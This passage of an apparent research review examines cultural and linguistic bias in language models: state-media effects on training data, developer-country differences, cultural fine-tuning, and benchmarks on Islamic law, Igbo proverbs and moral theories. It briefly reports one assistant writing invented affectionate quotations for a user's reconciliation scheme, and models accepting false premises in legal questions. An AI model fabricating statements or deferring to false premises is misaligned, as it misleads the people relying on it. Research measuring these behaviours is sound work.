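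However, one version of the instruction that controlled the reasoning language told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese. This assigns an identity as well as a language, so some of the 7.2 points may be an effect of cultural prompting. Li and colleagues recognized this risk and added a control for style. They say they manipulated only the model's written reasoning and don't claim to control its internal computation.

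The direction of the change matters more for cultural bias than its size. In the ordinary matched conditions, most models became more lenient when the language changed from English to Chinese. But the models were already more lenient than the human verdicts in the Chinese dataset, condemning the narrator in 29.7% of cases on average, compared with 50% for the humans. The change therefore took most models further from the Chinese verdicts, so a model's sensitivity to a language doesn't mean it is better aligned with the people who speak it.

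Li and colleagues also found that their coding scheme's single category for authority combined two concepts that Confucian ethics distinguishes, *xiao* (filial piety) and *zhong* (loyalty to institutions). The Reddit stories were mostly about families, while the Chinese ones were mostly about institutions. Splitting the category into *xiao* and *zhong* gave better predictions of the verdicts.

### Answers about China

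The effect of prompt language is best documented for political questions. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces one possible cause from the training data to the models' answers.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions. The researchers also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text, which suggests that their training data also included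 such material.

The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model, additional training on state-coordinated documents. With as few as 6,400 of these documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. In one case, retraining changed the model's description of China from autocratic to democratic. Smaller effects appeared in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

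Commercial models' answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if the models had learned from the same material. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which answer came from which language, rated the Chinese one as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries that each have a dominant language of their own, answers in that language were also more favourable to those in power where the press was less free.

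Nearly all the models in the published paper are now obsolete, so Messing, one of its co-authors, reran the main studies on current ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Every current model tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

No single step proves the whole chain. Only the training experiment manipulates the data, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents tend to influence a model more than others, so the same 6,400 documents scattered through ordinary pre-training could have a much smaller effect. The comparison across countries is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many other ways. A model might also adjust its tone because the language of a question suggests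 who is asking. Still, the steps fit together well, and the experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect.

Other studies confirm that the effect isn't confined to Chinese companies. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias* is one, with 11 models from several countries:

 every one of them gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, wherever its developer was based. The paper, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), presents this as an association and not a proven cause, since it involved no change to any training data. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. Framing that matched the Chinese state's position appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. After controlling for where the model came from, Chinese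 prompts raised the odds of such framing 3.67 times.

Web search can also make a chatbot's answers differ by language, even if the developer has thoroughly cleaned the training data. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English, which Lin and Blachez attribute to differences between the media the tools draw on in each language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, also reports that retrieving state media aimed at foreign audiences widens the differences between a system's answers in different languages.

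None of this makes a model's answers more Confucian. Chinese-language state media carry the government's position, which differs from the intellectual traditions of people who write in Chinese. A researcher who found "more Chinese" answers to Chinese prompts would need to check whether the answers reflected more of the government's position or more of those traditions.

### The developer's country

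*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from developers in several parts of the world. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Buyl and colleagues had each model describe 3,991 political figures, using simple prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," to avoid asking for opinions directly. In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They tested each model in up to six languages. They also tagged the figures with 61 political labels, such as support for the European Union, to see which causes the people each model described favourably stood for.

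Models from Western countries were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were more positive about figures who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China. The two models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini was much more positive about progressive figures than xAI's Grok was, and among Chinese models Alibaba's Qwen looked more international than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

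The sample includes many political figures but few developers, with four Chinese models, three Russian and two Arab. Adding another thousand politicians would measure the Arab models, Jais and Silma, more precisely, but would add no evidence about what Arab developers in general produce. Silma is also small, with 9 billion parameters compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama, so differences in ability could be mistaken for differences in ideology.

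Prompt language is also confounded with the developer's country. Buyl and colleagues questioned each model only in the languages it supported, then averaged the results for each region. Jais and Silma support Arabic and English, so half of the Arab region's results came from Arabic prompts, compared with about one in eight for the Western models. The regional differences also resembled the differences between the regions' main languages, as one would expect if language partly caused them. Comparing every model in English alone would remove this problem. The study's most vivid contrast is fully confounded, because it compares Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. In that comparison, the American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

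Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes. They also avoid calling any model biased, because they doubt there is a neutral position from which to measure bias. Their title suggests a stronger conclusion. A safer reading is that developers somehow make a difference, since models from the same country disagreed even when answering in the same language.

Kan, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to examining intellectual traditions in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They report that Western models consistently prioritised individualistic values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting", first in pre-training and then when developers refine the model with human feedback. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot show that either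 stage was responsible, and a four-page workshop paper is limited evidence for a general contrast between East and West. Ranking harmony highly also does not show that a model can reason as a Confucian would.

Other results go against the idea that models favour their home populations. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with people in the United States, Slovakia (used because the survey wave did not include Poland) and China. None of the models matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents, with a distance of 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the comparison uses only one question, how important God is in the respondent's life, and 52% of Chinese respondents gave the lowest of ten possible answers. A model that gives answers near the middle of the scale will match China poorly on that question, whoever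 built it. Qwen3-4B was also by far the smallest of the three models.

Despite these findings, a developer's country could still strongly affect a model's answers on particular topics, such as that country's government, even if it hardly affects answers about God. Messing compared nine current models in Chinese and again in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China both times. Language can't explain this difference, because all nine models were using the same language in each comparison.

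### Changing the training

Researchers can get better evidence about causes by retraining a model and comparing it with the original. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, specialised set of examples, is cheap enough for a university group. Most groups use LoRA, which leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish and Chinese models from their comparison. For each model, they picked the five demographic groups it matched worst and trained it on those groups' answers to World Values Survey questions, holding back the question about God for the test. Training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

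Before fine-tuning, the Polish model, Bielik, gave noncommittal answers. When prompted to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it rated the importance of God 5 out of 10 in 90% of its responses, while 37% of real men in that group chose 10. Fine-tuning reduced the model's misalignment by 16.8%, with improvements for all five groups. The gain therefore carried over to a question outside the training data, but this was only one question, and it came from the same survey.

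The fine-tuning also had a drawback. The groups Bielik matched worst changed entirely, from American groups to elderly Chinese people. Perhaps the model had learned to give more religious answers for everybody. An average over all groups would have hidden this change, so anyone who reports a gain from cultural fine-tuning should also report the results for groups outside the training data.

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained models on conversations instead of survey answers. They used a large Llama model to generate conversations between pairs of characters in everyday situations, such as a mentor and a student discussing a research project, with names and settings adapted to a country. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations. A model then labelled the intention behind each turn and whether it reflected a cultural expectation,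 for example that a junior person in China should sound humble when speaking to a senior one. Smaller models were trained to continue the conversations and to identify the intentions.

The test used 44 World Values Survey questions and 1,000 simulated respondents for each of five countries. The table shows the divergence between people's answers and those of three of the seven models, before and after training. Lower is better, and zero would be a perfect match.

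| | Five-country average | China | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 → 0.511 | 0.596 → 0.546 | 0.672 → 0.494 | 0.539 → 0.463 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 → 0.603 | 0.622 → 0.617 | 0.641 → 0.641 | 0.507 → 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 → 0.488 | 0.569 → 0.592 | 0.461 → 0.461 | 0.451 → 0.439 |

The average improved for six of the seven models, but the method helped Llama considerably, did almost nothing for Mistral and made Qwen slightly worse, especially on China. Qwen's answers were closest to the human ones at the start, so it had the least room to improve.

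Transfer from conversations to survey questions is less demanding than it looks, because the prompts that generated the conversations included cultural information from Hofstede's dimensions and the survey-based Inglehart–Welzel map. The smaller models were also learning from a larger model's portrayal of how Chinese or Mexican people talk, which may include stereotypes. Neither experiment tested whether the retrained models gave users better advice or reasoned better within a tradition.

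Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai that separated the content of the training data from its language. A model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms outperformed one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. This agrees with CAMeL's finding that Arabic text alone didn't give models an Arab outlook. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report a study by Choenni and colleagues in which further training on general material, such as news or the Bible, shifted models' values but didn't reliably move them towards a chosen culture.

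The effect of post-training can be studied by comparing a model before and after it. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado, who found that conversational models leaned left on political tests while the versions without that training were comparatively neutral. This suggests that post-training is a source of the lean, but the neutral scores may just be noise, because a model that has only learned to continue text often answers questionnaires erratically, and erratic answers average out near the middle.

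### What each design can isolate

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in several languages (Farid and colleagues) | The model | Language of the question and the reasoning | Translation, weaker skills in some languages, assumptions about the user |
| Mixed language conditions (Li and colleagues) | The model and the story | Each language separately | The identity in the instruction |
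| Models from different countries (Buyl and colleagues, Kan and colleagues) | The questions | The developer and everything that comes with it | Data, post-training, size, law, and sometimes language |
| One model before and after extra training (Waight and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | The starting model | The added training | Order and amount of training, side effects of the method |

Varying the prompt language can show that language affects a trained model's answers, but not why, because the model learned from different text in each language and may also have had different post-training in each. Retraining comes closest to isolating a cause. It shows how a given set of documents can affect a model, but doesn't measure how much such documents contributed to commercial products.

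Comparing whole models from different countries does not show what caused the differences between them. Suppose a Chinese model avoids criticising the Chinese government. The pre-training text might have contained little criticism, the developer might have filtered criticism out, or post-training might have taught the model to avoid it. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company could comply at any of these stages or by putting a separate filter on the product. Testing a hundred more Chinese models would not distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all the models would have been subject to the same law and trained on much the same Chinese web text.

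The effect of law is especially hard to isolate because it works through the other factors. If companies obey the law by changing the data and post-training, a researcher can't hold those fixed and change only the law. Researchers could compare versions of one model that a company prepares for different jurisdictions, or test a downloadable model with and without the company's own filters. They could learn much more if developers released the model from before post-training, along with a record of what they added and removed.

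## Exams on the texts and customs of a tradition

Exam questions have right and wrong answers, unlike questions in a survey of values. For example, a model is wrong if it says al-Ghazali would let the passengers on a sinking ship throw someone overboard. Exams mainly measure knowledge, one of the four targets, although the harder ones also require a model to explain or apply a ruling. Because scholars within a tradition disagree, examiners have to find questions that still have right answers.

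### Islamic scholarship as an exam subject

*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced IslamicTurathBench, an exam of 3,465 questions in Arabic on *turath*, the Arabic word for an inherited body of scholarship. The questions come from 35 works written over more than twelve centuries. They are divided almost equally among seven disciplines: the sciences of the Qur'an, the sciences of hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did), theology, legal theory, law, Sufism and the Prophet's biography. The legal theory sources include *al-Mustasfa*, in which al-Ghazali discusses the captives and the sinking ship.

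The exam has three levels. Beginner questions come mostly from modern introductory manuals and test direct recall, for example of when a fasting person must break the fast. An intermediate question asks whether, on the stronger view in the Shafi'i school, a woman may act as the agent who divorces her husband's other wife. One advanced question describes conjoined twins with one head, four arms and four legs, states that jurists count them as two heirs, and asks for the legal reason.

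The questions also come in three formats: 2,276 are multiple choice with four options, 417 ask for an open answer based on a supplied passage, and 772 ask for an open answer without a passage. The formats make very different demands. One passage, for example, lists five kinds of "implication by contrast", a way of inferring from a rule about one case that other cases fall outside it, and the question asks for the five kinds. A model could answer by reading carefully, without having learned any Islamic legal theory. Another question asks, without a passage, for the five categories into which Islamic law sorts human acts, which the model has to know already.

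A researcher in Islamic studies chose the passages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from them. She discarded the unsuitable drafts and edited the rest, and three professors then checked the edited questions.

### Making a disputed question answerable

Where scholars disagree, Gaben and colleagues name a book, an author or a school in the question so that it has a single right answer. For example, the Sunni schools of law differ on whether an adult woman may contract her own marriage, so a question about this could specify the dominant Hanafi view.

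A question can be hard even when it names a school. One multiple-choice item concerns a report of what one of the Prophet's Companions said or did in a matter of pure worship, where analogy is no help. Al-Shafi'i's later doctrine was that a Companion's opinion is not binding, and the test-taker must identify what leading scholars of his school inferred from that doctrine for this case. A model that knew only the general rule would probably choose the option that rejects the report, because it would miss the exception these scholars made. They reasoned that a Companion could only have learned such a thing from the Prophet.

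For 32 of the open questions, Gaben and colleagues instead accept any of several listed answers, or any given number of them.

People who ask a chatbot about marriage often don't name a school of law, and a good answer would then tell them that the schools differ. A question that names the school tests whether a model can answer from within it (Sorensen and colleagues would call this steerable pluralism), but not whether the model would mention the disagreement without being asked. All six works in the law section are also by Shafi'i authors, so a model could do very well on that section and still be unreliable on Hanafi or Maliki law. Gaben and colleagues acknowledge that the law questions don't cover every school.

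*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions with a single answer grounded in the texts and leaves disputed ones to future work. This makes its 3,810 questions easier to mark but excludes most of what jurists argue about.

In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) measure which Sunni schools a model favours when the schools disagree. In 800 of the questions, each of the four options is correct according to a different school, and the question asks for "the ruling" without naming a school. The researchers count how often a model picks each school's answer. This applies the equal-shares standard within one tradition, with a target of 25% for each school.

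They report that Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly, while GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. They also report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. These results are hard to reconcile. The usual measure of unevenness is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(n_i - 200)^2}{200},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the model picked school $i$ and 200 is an equal share of 800. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, it gave about 285 Hanbali answers. Even if the other 515 were perfectly balanced, $\chi^2$ would be about 48, three times the 16.06 reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Either far fewer answers went into the calculation or one of the figures is wrong.

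Models built for Arabic leaned slightly towards Hanafi answers. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that this could reflect training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This explanation is also doubtful, because Hanafi law is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali. The design is still good, and a fifth option stating that the schools disagree would improve it.

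### What the models scored

Gaben and colleagues tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. A program marked the multiple-choice answers. For open answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately marked each one from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. When their marks differed by more than 0.2, which happened for 18.4% of open answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the mark.

The overall score gives every combination of discipline, format and level the same weight. If $S_{d,t,k}$ is a system's average mark in discipline $d$, format $t$ and level $k$, and $C$ is the set of combinations that contain questions, then

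$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(d,t,k) \in C} S_{d,t,k}.$$

Multiple-choice questions therefore supply about a third of the score, although they make up about two-thirds of the exam.

| System | Overall | Multiple choice | Open, passage supplied | Open, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.889 | 0.946 | 0.923 | 0.796 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.826 | 0.852 | 0.942 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.926 | 0.593 |
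| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.765 | 0.798 | 0.915 | 0.583 |
| ALLaM-2-34B | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.871 | 0.621 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.746 | 0.831 | 0.799 | 0.617 |
| Islamic-RAG | 0.745 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.595 |
| Jais-2-70B | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.538 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.811 | 0.373 |
| ALLaM-2-7B | 0.543 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.338 |
| Average of the ten | | 0.808 | 0.843 | 0.574 |

The six lowest-ranked systems are the ones built for Arabic or for Islamic questions. Most of them are much smaller than the other systems, so their low ranking doesn't show that specialised training is useless. ALLaM-2-34B has about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, yet it did slightly better on open questions without a passage.

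The drop from 0.843 to 0.574 is more informative than the ranking. Most of these systems can read a passage of classical Arabic scholarship and answer questions about it, but they are much worse at producing the same kind of material from memory. Even beginner questions averaged only 0.679 without a passage. The systems were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its answers to these questions averaged 0.247 higher than its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

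Bhatia and colleagues found that letting a model look things up improved its score on their own exam. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 21.9% of the questions correctly from memory, 38.9% when a program retrieved Qur'anic verses for it, and 48.9% when it could run repeated searches and read verses before answering. But a search can find the wrong text, and Fanar-Sadiq, which also looks up Islamic sources, scored only 0.617 on the open questions without a passage.

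Gemini 3 Pro's first place should be treated with some caution, because related models drafted the questions and helped to mark the open answers. Gaben and colleagues also used a trial run to look for faulty questions, and rechecked questions including those on which both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored poorly. This is a sensible check, but it is less likely to find errors in the answer key that both models shared, so the corrections probably favoured them. The effect can't be large, since the professors changed only 112 questions, or 3.2% of the exam. Gemini 3 Pro also led by almost ten points on multiple choice, where no judge was involved.

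### Three professors and a closed book

Three professors of Islamic studies averaged 0.754 on a sample of 148 questions. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.900, GPT-5.1 scored 0.818 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.767.

This doesn't mean that the models know more than the best scholars, because each professor answered questions in all seven disciplines, including those outside their speciality, without books or a search engine. Gaben and colleagues therefore call the panel a generalist baseline. A specialist in hadith would presumably do better on hadith, and any jurist giving a real ruling would look up the texts.

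Oddly, the professors also scored lower when they had a passage in front of them (0.632) than on open questions without one (0.748). The two sets of questions differ, so the second may have been harder. The professors may also have written short answers because they had sixty passages to get through, and lost marks because the judges were comparing them with complete reference answers. Gaben and colleagues withheld the individual responses to protect the professors' privacy, so outsiders can't check.

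Without a passage, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.771 to the professors' 0.748, a difference of about one question out of 42, and the other models in the published comparison scored lower than the professors.

### Recognising a ruling and stating it exactly

Current models score even higher on IslamicMMLU, which has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith and law. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8% across the three subjects, while GPT-3.5 had the lowest score of the 26 models, at 39.8%. Some of the questions contain traps. For example, a model may be asked what a given verse says when the chapter has no verse with that number, and the correct option is that there is no such verse.

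One of the hadith tasks, grading a report as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, has serious practical consequences. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.9% on it, well below its results on the other hadith tasks. Even this score may overstate the model's ability, because Abdelaal and colleagues took their "fabricated" examples from Arabic poems, which are easier to tell apart from hadith than forgeries written to pass as hadith. The exam also uses only Sunni sources, and all its law questions come from a single encyclopaedia.

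*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) requires models to write their answers to 718 questions. These are drawn from 38 legal texts in seven schools: the four Sunni schools, two Shia schools (Twelver and Zaydi), and the nearly extinct Zahiri school. GPT-5, the best of the nine models tested, answered 68% correctly, compared with 83.5% on the law questions in IslamicMMLU. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 20 points. The written format probably accounts for part of the difference, but Elmahjub and colleagues also deliberately favoured books that are less widely available online.

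GPT-5's reported hallucination rate of 21% includes every wrong answer, as well as every partly correct answer with a made-up detail, so it is not the share of answers containing invented rulings.

GPT-5 did better on some questions that experts consider advanced than on questions they consider moderate. It correctly answered 78% of questions about the reason behind a ruling, but only 47% of those asking for the conditions a text sets for a contract. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can write fluently about legal principles without accurately recalling the contents of the books. This is consistent with the results of IslamicTurathBench. Incomplete recall matters because a contract that meets only five of its six conditions is invalid.

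The exam is a much weaker test of whether a model can reason as a jurist would about a new case. Only 12 questions test this. One is how the rule against selling what one doesn't own applies to a car the seller plans to buy next week. GPT-5 got nine right with no worked examples in the prompt and six right with them, but with so few questions, the difference may well be due to chance.

Small tasks distort the overall score too, since it is a plain average over 13 tasks of very unequal size. The task of checking whether a named book discusses a concept has 267 questions, while the task of comparing positions across schools has only five. GPT-5 got one of those five right without worked examples and three with them. The two extra correct answers added 3.1 points to its overall score, more than its whole improvement from 65.4% to 67.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 65.6%, is therefore about level with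 GPT-5.

Elmahjub and colleagues also wrote 51 questions that each contain a false assumption. For example, they asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later, although he set only six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the false assumptions, GPT-5 accepted nine, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. Newer models have replaced most of these, but the test is worth repeating because people who ask a chatbot about religious law will often have some detail wrong.

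### From knowledge to conduct

A model that knows a religious tradition well can still give bad advice. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tried to measure how a model's advice affects a religious person who receives it. The name comes from a hadith that compares a good companion to a perfume seller, whose scent rubs off on visitors, and a bad one to a blacksmith, whose sparks burn their clothes.

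The 140 scenarios come from *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and hadiths that the jurist al-Nawawi arranged by virtue and vice. Each scenario presents a situation rather than a quiz question. For the chapter on backbiting, for instance, a user asks for help with a message telling the team what a credit-stealing colleague is really like. After the model's first reply, the user pushes back in one of six ways, such as asking it to skip the religious part, quoting a false ruling, or saying "if you cared about me you'd help". Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rate each reply against the texts in the chapter, from −1 for harmful company to +1 for counsel in the manner of the Prophet.

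The table shows the scores after the pushback for four of the eight systems. Ansari is an Islamic assistant built on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| System | User's faith not stated | User said to be a practising Muslim | One-page guide added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |

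GPT-5.5 evidently has most of the knowledge it needs, since its score rises by 0.46 when the user states their religion (rounding accounts for the last digit). The first column is harder to interpret. A low score there means that the model didn't offer Islamic counsel, which is a fault only if it should have assumed the user was Muslim. In 98 of the 140 scenarios the problem could be anyone's, and a model that answers an unidentified user in secular terms may be doing what most such users want. The middle column is a fairer test of whether a model can serve a Muslim user well.

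One scenario shows how much knowledge and conduct can differ. A user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other spoke affectionately of him. Ansari found a genuine hadith that permits an untruth to make peace between people, told the user that the plan was highly praised, and wrote the messages. The judges gave this response the lowest mark. They gave the highest to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was working from the one-page guide and refused to invent quotations.

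It is not at all clear that Ansari was wrong by the tradition's own standards. Al-Nawawi's collection has a chapter on permissible lies, which he allowed when a good end can't be reached truthfully. A jurist might reasonably ask whether the truth would have worked here, and disagree with the judges either way. The two judges gave the same mark only 66% of the time. Kadous and Olsen say that scholars have not yet formally reviewed the scenarios, texts and a sample of the marks, and must do so before anyone draws conclusions about how models should behave. For now, JaleesBench is better evidence of how much models change their advice when they are told whom they are advising than of how good the advice is.

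### Igbo proverbs and African customs

Much African thought is in proverbs and oral tradition, which are harder to turn into an exam than legal manuals are. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents one such exam, with 296 questions in both English and Igbo. The Igbo are a people of southern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. Native speakers checked each question and changed or dropped any they couldn't agree on.

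It tests ideas as well as customs. One question asks for the practical lesson in the proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach, and another asks what counts as a good death in Igbo cosmology. Others are about food, festivals and etiquette, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts.

Every question comes in two forms, one with four options and one that requires an explanation of two to four sentences. Uzor and colleagues compared these forms on a sample of 59 questions, asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but a native-speaking linguist rated only 26.0% of its explanations fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%.

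The multiple-choice form may be too easy because some of the wrong options are obviously wrong. One Igbo proverb means that people share things first among the extended family and then within each household. A wrong option says that resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A student who knew nothing about Igbo culture would probably rule it out.

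A single linguist marked all 1,415 explanations, and proverbs can support more than one reading, so the marks may be too harsh, or at least too dependent on one person's judgment. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the other seven models' explanations, it gave much higher marks for cultural accuracy and agreed poorly with the linguist. The linguist is the better authority on Igbo culture, but marks from a second linguist would show how much of the disagreement comes from Gemini. All eight models are also well behind current ones, so the size of the gap in 2026's best models is unknown.

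The language of the exam raised some scores and lowered others. Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations averaged 0.24 out of 2 for accuracy in English and 0.78 when the exam was entirely in Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B's multiple-choice score fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo. Testing only in English can therefore miss some of what a model knows about a tradition, but weak language skills can look like ignorance if the test is only in the tradition's own language.

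*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers more of Africa but less of its intellectual traditions. Native speakers wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in 15 languages from 12 countries, each about a picture of everyday life. The dataset also includes recordings of the questions and answers, because many African languages are mainly spoken. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 79% of the English multiple-choice questions right but only 38% when it had to answer in its own words.

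Guessing can't account for that difference. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, it will get $p = k + \frac{1}{4}(1-k)$ right, so

$$k = \frac{p - \frac{1}{4}}{\frac{3}{4}}.$$

For $p = 0.79$, this gives 0.72, still nearly twice 0.38. The model must be using the options to recall a name or to rule out implausible answers. Marking valid alternative answers as wrong could explain some of the rest of the gap.

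The smaller open-weight models scored close to zero on open-ended questions spoken in African languages. Tonja and colleagues checked whether these models could identify or transcribe the languages. The two Qwen models identified them correctly only 2% to 4% of the time, so we can learn almost nothing from their answers about what they know of African cultures.

Questions written from an outside template can assume customs that a culture doesn't have. Uzor and colleagues found that BLEnD, an earlier benchmark of everyday knowledge, includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

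Neither African exam covers philosophical argument. The Igbo philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people attain personhood by degrees, but a model could explain every proverb in the Igbo exam without being able to explain Gyekye's objection to this view. An exam on that debate could name its sources, as IslamicTurathBench does. Examiners could mark an account of how Gyekye would answer Menkiti, even though African philosophers don't agree on whether a person who neglects the community loses moral standing.

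### Chinese, Indian and Latin American material

Reading a tradition's texts and reasoning with them are separate skills, and an exam on classical Chinese can easily test only the first. ACLUE, which Zhang and Li introduced in 2023, has 15 tasks in ancient Chinese, many of them on the language itself, such as the meanings of characters. A model needs these skills to read the *Analects* in the original, but it could have all of them and still be unable to explain why Confucius accepted the new cap and rejected the new way of bowing.

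SANSKRITI (Maji et al., 2025) has more than 21,000 questions from every Indian state and union territory, on subjects including food, festivals, dance, dress and religion. They mostly test knowledge of customs and facts. Testing whether a model can follow an argument between schools of Indian philosophy would require different questions.

Naming a source in the question would work well for both regions. A model asked whether human nature is good according to Confucianism could defend either answer, because Mencius held that it is good and Xunzi held that it is bad. Within the Hindu school of Vedanta, Shankara taught that the self is identical with Brahman, the ultimate reality, while Madhva taught that the two are eternally distinct. Buddhist schools disagreed about whether a person exists in any sense beyond the physical and mental processes that make one up. In each case, a question that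 names the thinker or school has a right answer, and examiners could then ask how the other side would object.

Some broad tests of everyday culture cover Latin America. BLEnD includes one Latin American country, Mexico. CVQA, the 2024 picture-based benchmark whose guidelines Tonja and colleagues adapted for Africa, covers several, including Brazil and Mexico. These questions can test whether a model recognises a dish or a festival, but not whether it understands the philosophy of liberation, whose adherents disagree about who "the people" are. An exam on that subject would need questions about what a particular thinker, such as the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel, meant by the term.

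### A test of moral theories

General tests of moral reasoning could fill some of these gaps, but only if they include the relevant traditions. The MoReBench-Theory part of *MoReBench* (2025) has 150 examples that test whether a model can reason within a given moral theory. It grades the reasoning as well as the verdict, so it comes closer than most exams to testing reasoning within a tradition.

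All five of its theories are Western: Kant's ethics of duty, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's ethics of virtue, and two theories that base morality on agreement, by the twentieth-century North American philosophers T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier. None comes from Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic or African ethics, so a model could earn full marks without being able to apply al-Ghazali's conditions to the passengers on the ship.

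The choice is defensible for a test of the theories that English-speaking philosophy departments usually teach, but a high score on such a test is not evidence of moral reasoning across cultures. The format would transfer easily to other traditions. Researchers could give a model the same kind of dilemma and tell it to reason as al-Ghazali or Gyekye would, provided people trained in those traditions wrote the marking criteria.

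## How WorldView-Bench counts traditions in open answers

WorldView-Bench tests whether a model brings up a tradition unprompted, which exams don't show. It gives the model open questions and counts how often the answers refer to Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American and other thought. It is the most direct comparison across these traditions so far.

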